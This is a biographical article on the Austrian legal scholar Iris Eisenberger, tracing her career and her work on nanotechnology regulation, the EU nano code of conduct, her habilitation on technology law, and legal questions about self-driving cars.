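# Iris Eisenberger: career and work in technology law, from BOKU to the University of Vienna

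## Who is Iris Eisenberger, and how did she become a public lawyer?

Iris Eisenberger (born 1972 in Graz) is an Austrian legal scholar who studies how law steers new technologies, from nanotechnology and automated driving to artificial intelligence. Since March 2022 she has been Professor of Innovation and Public Law at the University of Vienna. Public law, chiefly constitutional and administrative law, governs the state's organisation and powers and its relations with individuals. For example, a company's permit to test a self-driving bus on a public road is a matter of public law, while its dispute with a battery supplier over a late delivery falls under private law, which is mostly outside her field.

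Eisenberger writes in her University of Vienna CV, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, M.Sc. (LSE)*, that she deals with "both the law of innovation and innovation in law". Roughly, the first phrase refers to the rules for new products and for research, and the second to how law itself changes. The university's directory entry, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Iris Eisenberger, MSc*, lists her as deputy head of the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law.

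### Posts and dates

The most detailed CV gives months for many entries. It accompanies *Kritisch nachfragende Studierende sind erfrischend* ("Students who ask critical questions are refreshing"), a January 2017 interview from the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences, Vienna (BOKU), which has its own Institute of Law. The list follows that CV where possible, and takes the Constitutional Service and the later chairs from the University of Vienna.

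- 1996–2000: assistant in public law, University of Graz (full-time from October 1996)
- 1999–2000: Constitutional Service of the Federal Chancellery
- 2000–2014: university assistant, Institute for Constitutional and Administrative Law, University of Vienna
- September–December 2007: visiting researcher, European University Institute, Florence
- 2008–2009: postdoctoral fellow, Harvard University
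- 2009–2010: visiting scholar, University of Freiburg
- June–October 2014: self-employed scholar, writing studies for the science ministry and the standards body Austrian Standards, and opinions for law firms
- May 2015: assistant professor on the tenure track, University of Vienna
- January 2016–February 2020: Professor of Law and head of the Institute of Law, BOKU
- March 2020–February 2022: Professor of Public Law and European Economic Law, University of Graz
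- Since March 2022: Professor of Innovation and Public Law, University of Vienna

Eisenberger's University of Vienna and BOKU CVs differ in two places. The Vienna CV ends her Graz assistantship in 1999, when she went to the Chancellery, while BOKU's ends it in 2000 and omits the Chancellery. With BOKU's date the two posts overlap, which may be due to rounding. The Vienna CV also combines Florence, Harvard and Freiburg in one entry for 2007–2010, while BOKU's mentions fellowship funding only for Harvard and Freiburg. The European Forum Alpbach's biography, *Dr. M.Sc. Iris EISENBERGER*, mentions early work for the Austrian and European Parliaments, and the University of Graz adds the European Commission, but neither gives dates.

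Between her posts at BOKU and the University of Vienna, Eisenberger held the Graz chair for two years, at the faculty where she had studied. She succeeded Stefan Storr there, as the University of Graz announced when she arrived.

An Austrian academic career usually starts with a post as a university assistant, a salaried research and teaching job that leaves a graduate time to write a doctorate. A University of Vienna advert for a predoctoral assistant in Eisenberger's present team asks applicants for their ideas for a doctoral project. A postdoctoral assistantship follows. The university's *University Assistant postdoctoral* describes one in her team that runs for six years from December 2025. The main hurdle at this stage is the habilitation, which gives a scholar the right to teach a subject independently and usually involves writing a second major thesis. The scholar can then compete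 for a chair, for which the university holds hearings and ranks the candidates.

Eisenberger completed her doctorate in November 2004 and her habilitation in October 2014. According to the University of Vienna's *List of Lectures and Organised Events*, she gave her habilitation colloquium on 23 September 2014, on academic publishing "between duty and prohibition". The habilitation gave her the right to teach constitutional law, administrative law and the related parts of European law. She took up the tenure-track post in May 2015. The same list records her application lecture at BOKU on 16 June, on the legal problems of using drones in the university's research. BOKU ranked her first among the candidates that month. She held the tenure-track post for about eight months.

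### Graz, Vienna and London

After leaving school, Eisenberger travelled through South America for a year. According to the BOKU interview, the extreme poverty and injustice she saw there strengthened her wish to work on human rights. She studied law in Graz from 1990 to 1996, with an Erasmus year in Valladolid in 1992–93. In 1993–94 she took the Graz course in legal informatics, the study of computing in legal work and of the law that applies to it. Her first articles had little to do with technology. The University of Graz's *Verzeichnis der Publikationen*, a list of her publications up to 2019, includes articles from the late 1990s on shopping centres, court fees and the tobacco advertising directive. The closest to technology is a 1998 article on the authorities under the new Telecommunications Act.

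During those years she worked on European law. Austria had joined the European Union in 1995, and Reinhard Rack, whose assistant she was in Graz, worked at an institute for Austrian, European and comparative public law. With Rack and five others she wrote a 1997 chapter on democratic law-making in a common Europe. In 1999 she and W. Urbantschitsch published an article on references, a drafting device in which a national statute points to a European rule instead of restating it. This saves work, but it raises a constitutional question because the national parliament did not write the text that binds citizens. In February 2000 she lectured on such references at the Federal Chancellery, at an event of the Constitutional Service, the government's in-house constitutional lawyers.

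In 2000 she moved to the University of Vienna as assistant to Bernd-Christian Funk, and from January 2012 she worked for Manfred Stelzer. Her ties to both continued after these jobs ended. She co-edited the volume for Funk's sixtieth birthday in 2003, and at a 2022 symposium in his honour she drew lessons for the use of AI from his writing on expert witnesses. With Stelzer she wrote a sixty-page handbook chapter on genetic engineering law. Her first book, *Die Maßnahmenbeschwerde* (2006), with D. Ennöckl and W. Helm, also dates from these years. It is a conventional work of administrative law about the complaint a person can bring when an authority uses direct force or issues an on-the-spot order, for example in an arrest.

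Eisenberger's one departure from law was a master's degree in political theory, which she completed with distinction at the London School of Economics in 2001–02 on a Chevening scholarship from the British government. She continued to work on the subject. In 2005 she commented on a lecture by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas under the title "Tolerating the Intolerant", and published a chapter on whether multiculturalism is the antithesis of liberalism. Her later nanotechnology project, which discusses democratic deficits and equity within society, also seems to draw on her training in political theory, though she does not make the connection herself.

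Eisenberger's last degree was a doctorate, which she received in Graz in November 2004, although she had been working in Vienna for four years. Her thesis dealt with the conflict between Community law (the law of the European Community, now part of EU law) and national law over film subsidies. Governments pay for films because they want a national cinema, while Community law restricts state aid that distorts competition between member states and allows for culture only as an exception. She had been working on the subject since at least November 1998, when she gave a talk in Graz on European film policy. The following year she published an article on MEDIA II, a European film funding programme, in which she examined what legal protection applicants have when officials award the money.

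### *juridikum* and the right to genetic information

From 2003 to 2008 Eisenberger edited *juridikum*, an Austrian journal of law and legal policy, with R. Faber, Ch. Hiebaum and O. Scheiber, and then stayed on its editorial board. Her interest in human rights, which dates from her school-leaving year, shows much more clearly in her work there than in her articles on trade law. She wrote about young men doing civilian instead of military service, whether historians of the Nazi period should name individuals, and a clause of the road traffic act that forbids standing around without a reason. In 2005 she introduced special issues on transitional justice (how a state deals with the crimes of a previous regime) and on legal ethnology.

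An article from 2003, written with E. Hödl for *juridikum*, is closer to her later work. In it, they asked whether Austria needed a fundamental right to the protection of genetic information, and they took the title from *Gattaca*, the 1997 film about a society that sorts people by their genes. That year they also published a short piece on genetic discrimination and what to expect from a new catalogue of fundamental rights. Such a catalogue was on the agenda of the constitutional convention that began work in Austria in 2003. A constitutional right binds later legislators, whereas a simple majority in parliament can repeal an ordinary statute on genetic testing.

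Eisenberger had worked on law and new technology before she made it her subject, but as a fundamental rights lawyer looking at one technology and one possible right. In 2006 she co-organised the annual conference of public law assistants, on law and medicine, and in July 2007 she spoke in the Austrian Parliament about electronic voting. She also did a good deal of other work in these years. As late as 16 October 2007, during her months in Florence, she gave a talk in Vienna on how to staff the administrative courts.

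### Florence, Harvard and Freiburg

Four months later, on 20 February 2008, she spoke at the Harvard Kennedy School on the governance of emerging technologies, "particularly in the field of nanotechnology", the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Technology was her main subject from then on.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) supported Eisenberger's research at Harvard and Freiburg with an Erwin Schrödinger fellowship, which pays for Austrian researchers to work abroad. The fellowship ran from 23 June 2008 to 22 April 2010 and was worth €47,550, split equally between the two places. The project's German title translates as "State Steering of New Technologies", with nanotechnology as the example.

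For the project, she chose three fields in which companies use nanotechnology and the law differs a lot: medicines and medical devices, computers built into everyday surroundings, and construction materials. She planned to follow the law through a product's whole life, from development and market launch through use to disposal. In each field, she would examine how the state pursues four aims: controlling risk, promoting innovation, keeping development ethical and responsible, and balancing interests fairly within society. She wanted to identify the institutions, instruments and procedures used for each aim, and where they fall short of constitutional and democratic standards. She would use arrangements without such defects as models for reform, and draw comparisons with the United States and Germany.

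Harvard offered a different way of looking at the problem through science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how science and technology are made and how they shape society. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Yearbook 2008-2010* traces the field to two streams of research. In one, scholars treat science as a social institution with norms and practices that differ between cultures. In the other, they study the effects of technology and ask, for instance, who should take part in expert decisions and how. Sheila Jasanoff directed the programme, and its fellows included historians, anthropologists, sociologists and a few other lawyers.

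Technology assessment is a field related to STS but more practical, and it advises policymakers on the likely effects of a technology. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Zum europäischen Stand der Nanotechnologie-Begleitforschung*, the reasoning behind it is that nuclear power and genetic engineering had shown that the public does not automatically accept a modern technology, so it makes sense to look early for possible conflicts over a new one. Eisenberger would soon work with the Academy's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna.

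Her Harvard talks show how the large plan narrowed to a more specific question. On 18 April 2008, two months before the fellowship formally began, she spoke about conventional and newer tools for governing medical nano-devices in the European Union at the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's workshop *Emerging Technologies and Regulatory Cultures* (2008). On 30 September she presented the project as a whole. A week later, on 7 October, she gave a talk titled "Regulating Ethical Issues of Medical Nano Devices: Who gets to decide what?"

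For a public lawyer, answering this last question means showing where a body's authority comes from and who can overrule it. This is necessary when a statute leaves the ethics of a new implant to a committee, or its safety to a testing body, because those decisions affect citizens' rights. In her talk of 5 April 2009, Eisenberger extended the question to legal scholarship, describing how lawyers in Germany and Austria had recast the concept of human dignity during the dispute over stem cell research. On this view, academic lawyers are also among the people who decide, because their reading of "dignity" can settle what a laboratory may do.

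She spent the second half of the fellowship in Freiburg at the chair of Andreas Voßkuhle, a constitutional lawyer who by then was also a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. On 1 December 2009 she spoke there on accreditation in European product safety law, in which an official body certifies that private firms are competent to test products. This topic also concerns the question of who decides, because it gives private testers a role in the decision.

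She kept her Harvard contacts, joining the Science and Democracy Network, an international association of STS scholars, and later publishing with Monika Kurath, another Harvard fellow, who had spoken in the same session of the April 2008 workshop. *Cultures and Strategies in the Regulation of Nanotechnology* (Kurath, Nentwich and colleagues, 2014) compared the German-speaking countries and the European Union. Eisenberger's fellowship project was part of her habilitation thesis, which she had planned to finish by December 2009. The thesis is dated 2014, and the book was published as *Innovation im Recht* ("Innovation in Law") (Eisenberger, 2016).

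## What did she do for the Institute of Technology Assessment, and what does her habilitation argue?

Between 2010 and 2013, Eisenberger wrote five short dossiers and two working papers on nanotechnology law for the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) as an outside collaborator. Her CVs include no post there, and the institute's NanoTrust page lists her as an external expert from the University of Vienna. She was writing her habilitation thesis in the same years, and two of its four main chapters deal partly with nanotechnology rules.

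### NanoTrust and the dossiers

Under its director, Michael Nentwich, ITA began NanoTrust in October 2007 for the Austrian transport and innovation ministry. *NanoTrust-II* (Nentwich, Gazsó and colleagues, 2013) describes the team's main task as analysing what researchers knew about nanotechnology's opportunities, risks, and social and regulatory aspects, and making this knowledge available in Austria. The team also contributed to the government's nanotechnology action plan, ran conferences and kept a database of nano products on sale to Austrian consumers. The database had 491 entries in January 2010, but *NanoTrust* (Nentwich, Fiedeler and colleagues, 2010) explains that the team published only aggregate figures because it lacked the resources to check the entries properly.

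The team's best-known format was probably the dossier, a summary of about three to six pages on one topic. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *NanoTrust Dossiers* describes them as using "accessible language" on "a firm scientific base". The team wrote them mainly for politicians, officials, companies and interest groups. Readers had downloaded the dossiers more than 17,000 times by the end of 2012, and there were 39 of them by autumn 2013. The most popular covered cosmetics, coatings, textiles and carbon nanotubes, and did not include Eisenberger's.

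In the second phase of the project (2010–2013), outsiders worked for NanoTrust on temporary contracts, mostly doing research and co-writing dossiers. Eisenberger may have had such a contract for her later dossiers, but Nentwich and colleagues do not name the people who did. Her first three dossiers came out in April and May 2010, just as her Schrödinger fellowship was ending, so she presumably did at least some of the work on them as a fellow.

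The titles and dates below come from ITA's *NanoTrust-Dossiers* and the University of Graz publication list:

- April 2010: a dossier on nano regulation in the European Union
- May 2010: two dossiers on Austrian law, one on chemicals and products, the other on workplace safety, industrial plants and the environment
- 2010: *Kleine Teile, große Wirkung?* ("Small particles, big effect?"), a 35-page working paper on EU regulation
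- May 2012: a dossier on nano labelling, which she and her co-authors revised a year later
- October 2012: a dossier on the EU code of conduct for nano research
- 2012: a 24-page working paper on the same code

Eisenberger is the first author of all five dossiers and the only author of both working papers. Nentwich, Ulrich Fiedeler, André Gazsó and Myrtill Simkó co-wrote the three dossiers from 2010. But the same four names appear on nearly all NanoTrust dossiers of that time, including those on toxicology and textiles, so she probably did most of the legal analysis.

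She wrote the labelling dossier with Sabine Greßler and Nentwich. Labels had been part of the debate on nano regulation from the start, both in the member states and at EU level. *On voluntary and obligatory nano-labelling* (Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich 2012) reports that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment asked a group of 16 citizens about labelling in 2006. The group wanted cosmetics producers to state the particle size next to the ingredients, and textile producers to label products treated with nanomaterials. The revised version, *Zur freiwilligen und verpflichtenden Nano-Kennzeichnung von verbrauchernahen Produkten* (Eisenberger, Greßler and Nentwich), reports EU labelling duties for cosmetics, food and biocides. It adds that the member states had so far not acted on their own and that international voluntary labelling schemes had failed on the market. Eisenberger,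 Greßler and Nentwich also note that labels involve consumers in managing a product's risks, an idea that returns in the habilitation.

In 2014 Eisenberger published a comparison of nano regulation in the journal *NanoEthics* with Kurath, Nentwich and Torsten Fleischer, of the Karlsruhe institute for technology assessment. It was part of NanoPol, a joint project of ITA with partners in Karlsruhe, Basel, Zurich and Bern. According to Nentwich and colleagues, the partners first described each country along five dimensions: how nano policy developed and which actors shaped it, regulation, accompanying research (studies of risks and social effects alongside the technical work), the topics of debate, and public dialogue. Working groups then compared the countries on each dimension, and the article presents the comparison of regulation. The choice of countries makes sense for a lawyer because Germany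 and Austria share EU law while Switzerland makes its own rules. A German version appeared the same year in *Nano Risiko Governance*, edited by Gazsó and Julia Haslinger, along with reprints of Eisenberger's texts on labelling and the code of conduct.

### The code of conduct for nano research

In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research, the EU's first legal act specifically on nanotechnology. The Commission had been promoting a nanotechnology strategy since 2004. It chose a non-binding recommendation rather than starting by adapting the binding rules on chemicals, products or the environment, as one might have expected. It had originally wanted an international instrument but could not get agreement on one.

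Ruggiu (2015), in *The consolidation process of the EU regulatory framework on nanotechnologies*, sees the code as the high point of the flexible, experimental approach the EU took to nanotechnology from the 2000s. Eisenberger was more interested in what this flexibility means for the law, and in *EU-Verhaltenskodex Nanotechnologie* (2012) she examined the code's "rule-of-law and democratic aspects". ITA (2012) published a shorter version as a dossier by her and Nentwich, which repeats some passages word for word.

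The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 7 February 2008 on a code of conduct* has seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. Eisenberger and Nentwich rename some of them, for example calling "meaning" the principle of the common good and "inclusiveness" the principle of democracy.

Under these headings the Commission makes some far-reaching requests. Funding bodies should not support research that could violate fundamental rights or ethical principles, and applicants should attach a risk assessment to their proposals. Nobody should add nano-objects to food or the human body while their long-term risks are unknown. Researchers should be accountable to present and future generations for the social, environmental and health effects of their work.

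Eisenberger and Nentwich first ask whether the Commission had the power to issue such a code. The EU has only narrow powers over research, so the Commission relied mainly on its general power to make recommendations. Some lawyers doubted that this was enough, given the content and scope of the code and the strong pressure to follow it in practice. The dossier cites *Erste Stellungnahme zu der „Empfehlung der Kommission für einen Verhaltenskodex“*, a June 2008 paper by Vöneky and von Achenbach, two members of a Max Planck research group in Heidelberg. Eisenberger and Nentwich also give the counterargument that recommendations are meant to influence people without binding them, and that the treaty provides for them precisely where the EU lacks the power to regulate the substance. The Commission can therefore probably defend the code on this point, but much depends on the code's effects in practice.

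A recommendation can acquire legal force indirectly, when a binding text refers to it. By 2012, Dutch law obliged the national research funder to write the nano code into its grant contracts, so a researcher who accepted a grant had a contractual duty to follow it. An Austrian university could similarly refer to the code in its statutes, or the science ministry could include it in the performance agreements it signs with universities. The 2010–12 agreements mentioned another Commission recommendation, the charter for researchers, but not the nano code. Courts may also have to use a recommendation when they interpret other rules. And the Commission may have bound itself, because principles such as equal treatment can oblige an authority to stick to what it has announced. The authors therefore advise anyone who wants to keep the code voluntary to repeat the word "voluntary" in the binding text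 that refers to it.

Once the code has such effects, its vague language becomes a problem for the rule of law, because researchers should be able to tell in advance what a rule requires. The Commission gives priority to research in the general interest but defines this mostly through a few clear cases. It considers developing methods of risk assessment useful, but not making artificial viruses that could cause disease or doing research only to enhance human abilities. Nearly all research lies between these cases, and there the Commission refers to fundamental rights and "fundamental ethical principles" without saying which ones it means. The code is also ambiguous about accountability. The German version could mean legal liability or only a "culture of responsibility", while the English word "accountability" suggests that the Commission did not mean liability.

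The scope of the code had also become uncertain. The code covers man-made objects of 1 to 100 nanometres and excludes natural ones. But in 2011 the Commission recommended a general definition of nanomaterials that includes natural materials if at least half of the particles, by number, are in this size range. Eisenberger and Nentwich think this could change the scope of the code for the Commission itself.

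Their last objection concerns academic freedom. Under Article 17 of Austria's Basic Law of 1867, science and its teaching are free, with no conditions attached. General laws still apply to scientists, so a researcher who commits a crime in the laboratory cannot invoke Article 17. But according to the Austrian Constitutional Court, the state may not impose restrictions specifically intended to narrow this freedom. If Austria made the code binding, several parts would interfere with academic freedom: the priorities for certain research, the ethical review, the accountability of researchers, and the bans on research or its funding. Eisenberger and Nentwich say that each would have to meet the requirements of Article 17, but they do not conclude that all of them would be unconstitutional.

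The ITA dossier covers democracy in less detail, although the word is in the title of Eisenberger's working paper. The concern about democracy seems to follow from the argument about indirect effects. The Commission consulted the public for three months, but no parliament voted on the ethical standards in the code, and a funding agency can make them obligations by adding one sentence to a contract.

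Much of this criticism applies only if someone gives the code legal effect, and nobody in Austria had done so. As far as Eisenberger and Nentwich knew, the code played no role at the main Austrian funding bodies either. The Commission had planned to revise it every two years, but resistance from the member states stopped the first revision, and by 2012 they no longer expected one. They had more reason to worry about its successor, an initiative on "responsible research and innovation" that the Commission launched in March 2012. The Commission wanted to extend the code's principles, with their vague terms, from nanotechnology to all technologies, and from research to production and use.

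ITA had outside experts review its dossiers. One of the two reviewers of this dossier, Daniel Ennöckl, was outside ITA but had close professional ties to Eisenberger. He had written her first book with her, and both worked at a University of Vienna institute for constitutional and administrative law.

### *Innovation im Recht*

Eisenberger's habilitation thesis covers a much wider range of technologies. The book version, Eisenberger (2016), is volume 176 of the series *Forschungen aus Staat und Recht*.

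She opens the book with three inventions. Paro is a fluffy white robot, about 50 centimetres long, that looks like a baby seal and is supposed to help people with dementia. RoboRoach is a living cockroach with a chip attached, which the owner steers with a smartphone. It has been sold since 2014, for 99 dollars, as a teaching aid on how the brain and nervous system work. BankVis is software that analyses the people in a bank in real time, including their body language and movements, to detect a robbery before it happens.

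Eisenberger finds all three promising and disturbing. Paro could relieve care workers, but is it ethical to leave old people with a robot? Should humans be able to steer other living beings, and do we want the police to act on predictions? She does not try to answer these questions. As a constitutional lawyer, she asks who has the authority to answer them and within what limits, which is roughly the question of her Harvard talk of October 2008. As an administrative lawyer, she looks at the rules, bodies and procedures that legislators have created for such inventions.

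This only makes sense if legislators can influence technology. Eisenberger writes that Austrian legal scholars have traditionally been sceptical about this, and that many think technology follows its own laws. She answers that legislators have long regulated technology, usually with a goal in mind. With early machines and tools, they mostly wanted more rational production. As factories grew, they wanted to protect life and health. For nuclear power and genetic engineering, they wrote rules for gathering missing knowledge and balancing conflicting interests. Research on chimeras or human enhancement leaves people unsure what is right, so legislators try to offer guidance. With large systems such as the internet, they mainly try to give individuals a say.

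This history shows that legislators try to steer technology, but it alone doesn't refute sceptics who believe that technology follows its own laws, because they can reply that the attempts failed. Eisenberger seems aware of this gap, because she also sets out to show that the rules work, which requires the detailed analysis in the main part of the book.

From this history she derives seven paradigms, or typical aims, of technology law: rationalisation, averting danger, precaution against risk, promoting innovation, ethics, socio-economic compatibility and democratisation. She leaves out the first three because other scholars have already written a lot about them. She devotes a chapter to each of the other four, analysing typical regulatory techniques, i.e. types of legal provision that legislators use to reach a goal.

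| Paradigm | Techniques in the chapter |
| --- | --- |
| Promoting innovation | EU definitions of nanomaterials; clauses that state a law's objectives; technical standards "as an offer" |
| Ethics | Bans on innovations; ethics clauses |
| Socio-economic compatibility | Clauses on social compatibility; technology clauses |
| Democratisation | Nano labelling duties; the "democracy principle" in administrative law |

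Standards "as an offer" occur mainly in product law, where a manufacturer can typically show that a product is safe either by following a technical standard or in some other way. A technology clause ties a legal duty to technical progress, for example by requiring a factory to use state-of-the-art filters. The duty then becomes stricter as filters improve, without a new vote in parliament.

Eisenberger wants to describe which techniques legislators use, what they have in common and how they spread, not to find the best one. She does not claim that her collection is complete, so it is hard to criticise her for leaving out a particular statute. But she also wants to show that legislators use these techniques systematically and not by accident, and her choice of examples matters for that claim.

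Her main constitutional point is that the techniques shift the power to make decisions and define terms within the legal system. Engineers, for example, largely determine the state of the art in filters. Such shifts are often legal, because the constitution and EU law leave legislators a lot of room for political choices. Eisenberger examines when legislators exceed these limits, and is especially interested in cases where they justify a rule, or the lack of one, with arguments from the technology itself. The Commission's 2011 definition of nanomaterials uses a threshold of 50%, but allows a lower one, down to 1%, where concerns about the environment, health, safety or competitiveness justify it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how much caution is appropriate, even though the figure looks like a scientific fact.

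Suppose, for example, that Austria copied the sentence from the nano code into a statute, so that a public agency may not fund research that could violate "fundamental ethical principles". A team applies for money to develop an implant that restores hearing and might later give healthy people better hearing than normal. Parliament has not said whether that later use is acceptable, so the agency has to decide, and it will probably ask an ethics committee. If the committee thinks the possible later use violates human dignity, the team gets no money, and in effect a few experts have decided what dignity means for this kind of research.

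The limits from the ITA dossier apply here. The clause is aimed at research itself, unlike a general criminal law, so the agency must consider Article 17. Eisenberger and Nentwich count funding bans among the interferences with academic freedom. This is plausible where most research depends on public money, although one could object that nobody has a right to a grant and that the team can still look for money elsewhere. The clause is also so vague that the team could hardly have predicted the result. Parliament could reduce both problems by naming the principles it means and the body that applies them. Some Austrian universities already had a stronger version of this arrangement in 2012. In Salzburg, for instance, an ethics review based on unspecified principles could lead to a ban on the research.

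Labelling duties let each shopper decide whether to buy a sunscreen with a nano ingredient, whereas an authority that bans the ingredient decides for everyone. This explains why Eisenberger puts labelling under democratisation. It is a rather thin form of democracy, though, because buyers learn something about the ingredient's size from the word "nano" on a bottle, but not how dangerous it is.

In her conclusion she asks whether the techniques achieve their aims and what side effects they have. She treats this as a question for lawyers, though some lawyers would leave it to political scientists. She relies on the administrative lawyer Franz Merli, who argues that lawyers already make such judgements whenever they interpret a law by its purpose or test whether a measure is proportionate. Both require them to identify an aim and make assumptions about cause and effect. Merli's argument holds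 only if the aims come from the law itself, and Eisenberger keeps to this limit. In her view, a rule on new technology can be irrationally motivated or work badly and still be a political choice that the constitution allows.

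## What did she work on at BOKU and in Graz?

Eisenberger moved to BOKU in January 2016, the year *Innovation im Recht* came out as a book. BOKU's students learn to manage farms, forests, food and water, and many laws will apply to most of them in their work. *Mit Juristen reden lernen* ("Learning to talk to lawyers"), BOKU's January 2017 interview with her, lists environmental, agricultural, forestry and food law as the Institute of Law's classic fields.

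Other questions come up in research, such as when a scientist may bring water samples from Iceland to Austria. The institute also discussed whether a vegan may forbid hunting in his own forest. The Austrian Constitutional Court had just decided that landowners with ethical objections must tolerate hunting, and Eisenberger commented on the judgment with K. Bayer and K. Hackländer. The University of Graz publication list also includes articles from her BOKU years on drones in the life sciences, experiments on wild animals and "smart farming".

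She wanted BOKU students to recognise a legal problem and know when to ask a lawyer. She also wanted them to know what the people who draft laws need from scientists to regulate a technical matter properly. Whether they learned individual statutes mattered little to her.

In an interview BOKU published for her inaugural lecture of 12 January 2017, "Between Life Sciences and Legal Scholarship", Eisenberger says that legal scholars should engage with new technologies early and develop legal instruments that let society help decide how these develop. She argues that a development is hard to reverse once it exists. David Collingridge described a well-known difficulty with early intervention in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. Eisenberger's answer seems to be procedural, since she asks for society to have a say in the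 direction rather than for a correct forecast.

By 2017 she was also deputy head of BOKU's Department of Economics and Social Sciences, a member of the university's Senate and chair of its arbitration board. She was a visiting professor at the Technical University of Munich in 2017 and 2018.

In these years she worked most closely with Konrad Lachmayer, a professor at Sigmund Freud Private University. They had already edited the 2003 volume for Funk together. Between April 2016 and January 2020 they brought 26 guest speakers to BOKU for a lunchtime series on law, technology and society. Sheila Jasanoff came from Harvard in April 2018, and other speakers discussed energy markets, robot judges and the World Bank's role in cross-border rivers.

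### From algorithms to self-driving cars

Eisenberger had been working on autonomous machines since at least June 2011, when she gave a talk in Vienna on their "hidden strings". Later that year she published an article in *juridikum* on the power of algorithms, with a subtitle about the loss of the public sphere through online personalisation. Her concern was presumably that if a website shows every user different news, citizens have less in common to argue about.

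In April 2012 she and Christian Joachim Gruber asked in the newspaper *Die Presse* to whom the friendly voice in a car is politically responsible. For example, sending thousands of drivers down a quiet residential street is a kind of transport policy, but residents can't vote out the company that programmed the navigation system.

At BOKU she worked on a project, funded by the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG), on how to integrate autonomous vehicles into society. In April 2016 she and Lachmayer published a newspaper article with a headline about Austria squandering its chances with self-driving cars. On 4 May they held a conference at BOKU, and the papers became a book, *Autonomes Fahren und Recht* ("Autonomous Driving and Law") (Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger, 2017), with 13 chapters on subjects from traffic planning to criminal law. The third editor, Georg Eisenberger, is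 a lawyer and professor in Graz.

Austria already allowed test drives on public roads. *Einleitung*, by Eisenberger, Lachmayer and Eisenberger, summarises Lachmayer's chapter on the subject. He thinks the legislature had reacted by reflex, passing individual provisions without defining basic terms, and that the rules were too vague for the Austrian constitution, which requires statutes to give the authorities definite instructions. In 2018 he, Eisenberger and S. San Nicolò published an article on the procedure for such tests.

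### Cars that learn

Gruber and Eisenberger wrote the chapter on deep learning, a method by which a car learns to drive from recorded journeys. In 2017 most manufacturers still programmed their cars rule by rule. With that approach, a programmer has to decide what traffic law leaves open, such as how large a gap in the traffic the car needs before it turns into a road. The code therefore reflects the values of the programmer, the team and the company.

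With deep learning, people still set the goals, but the values come mainly from the data, and so from the drivers who produced it. Those drivers break rules, for example by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room or to get past a badly parked van. Gruber and Eisenberger see an advantage in this, because a car with human habits is easier for other people to predict and doesn't hold up traffic. The disadvantage is that nobody can guarantee that the car will obey the law.

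They suggest programming the most important safety rules conventionally, as a layer that overrules the learned behaviour in an emergency. It could check, for instance, that the selected speed is within the limit. They also consider a kind of driving licence for vehicles. A state body would admit a car to traffic after a set number of accident-free test kilometres or scenarios, perhaps virtual ones, and would re-examine it regularly.

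Punishment is harder. Gruber and Eisenberger leave open whether the owner, the passengers or the manufacturer should pay the fine if the car commits a minor offence. After a serious offence, the authorities could take the car off the road until an update makes a repeat unlikely. But if each car keeps learning by itself, cars of the same model will start to behave differently, and an update tested on the original software may not fix a particular car.

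### Who may program a choice between lives?

Eisenberger's own chapter is about the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. In the usual version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. A human driver in such an emergency has to react within a second, but the manufacturer of a self-driving car can decide years earlier how the car should respond, which makes the decision a matter for the law.

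If a self-driving car's brakes fail while two pedestrians are crossing ahead of it against a red light, it may be that the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist who is riding correctly. Eisenberger distinguishes strategies for such cases based on the persons, the outcome or the process, and tests them against fundamental rights.

An outcome-oriented program compares the number of deaths and steers into the cyclist. She considers this inadmissible because it necessarily weighs human lives against each other. A program that compares people's status or wealth will regularly violate the principle of equality. She thinks two other criteria might be compatible with fundamental rights in certain situations. One is whether people have followed the rules, which would protect the cyclist. The other is chance, with the program choosing at random. She had given a separate talk on chance in law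 in September 2016.

On who may decide, she argues that fundamental rights oblige the state to protect life. The state therefore may not allow algorithms that can decide over life and death onto the market without a legal framework, and a manufacturer may not settle the matter alone. Lachmayer reaches a similar conclusion from the principle of democracy, because private programmers steer people's behaviour. He suggests borrowing from environmental impact assessment to give the public some influence.

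The ban on counting lives is the part most open to dispute. If every car minimised deaths, each of us would be less likely to die in traffic, and nobody knows before an accident whether they will be the cyclist or one of the pedestrians. The counterargument is that a state whose constitution gives every life equal worth may not sacrifice one person to save two. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes.

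Rule-following also has a problem as a criterion, because a child who runs into the road after a ball is breaking a rule, and death is an absurd penalty for that. This may be why Eisenberger limits the criterion to certain situations.

Her chapter is also in some tension with the one she wrote with Gruber. Lawmakers can forbid programmers to write "spare the wealthier person", but a car that has learned from data may contain no such line. Programmers would then have to write the legal limits into the programmed safety layer, or an authority would have to test the car for forbidden patterns before admitting it.

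Germany legislated first, with its Autonomous Driving Act in summer 2021. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) examines whether and how far the act regulates such dilemmas. The act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. This ban matches Eisenberger's view on status and wealth, but the act doesn't expressly settle whether the system may consider how many people are at risk.

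### Nano-Norms-Nature

Eisenberger continued her nanotechnology work on a research platform that the University of Vienna funded from 2015 to 2019. Angela Kallhoff, a professor of ethics there, led the platform, and Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg, a postdoctoral researcher in science and technology studies, worked on it until 2018. Its research covered what happens when nanomaterials from products get into the environment and which rules, standards or restrictions are justified. In 2017 the platform split into a normative branch under Kallhoff and a geoscientific one under Thilo Hofmann. In the normative branch's final report, *Research Platform Nano-Norms-Nature*, Kallhoff and Moser (2019) admit that four years of work did not conclusively answer the main questions.

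Its workshop in May 2016 was about "safer by design", the idea that chemists should consider possible harm while developing a material, and choose a safer alternative that works equally well. Under the title "Design: Who gets to decide?", Eisenberger objected that such concepts concentrate on hazards to people and the environment, and tend to neglect freedom of choice, equality and public participation. She also argued that they transfer the power to set norms from elected parliaments to universities and companies.

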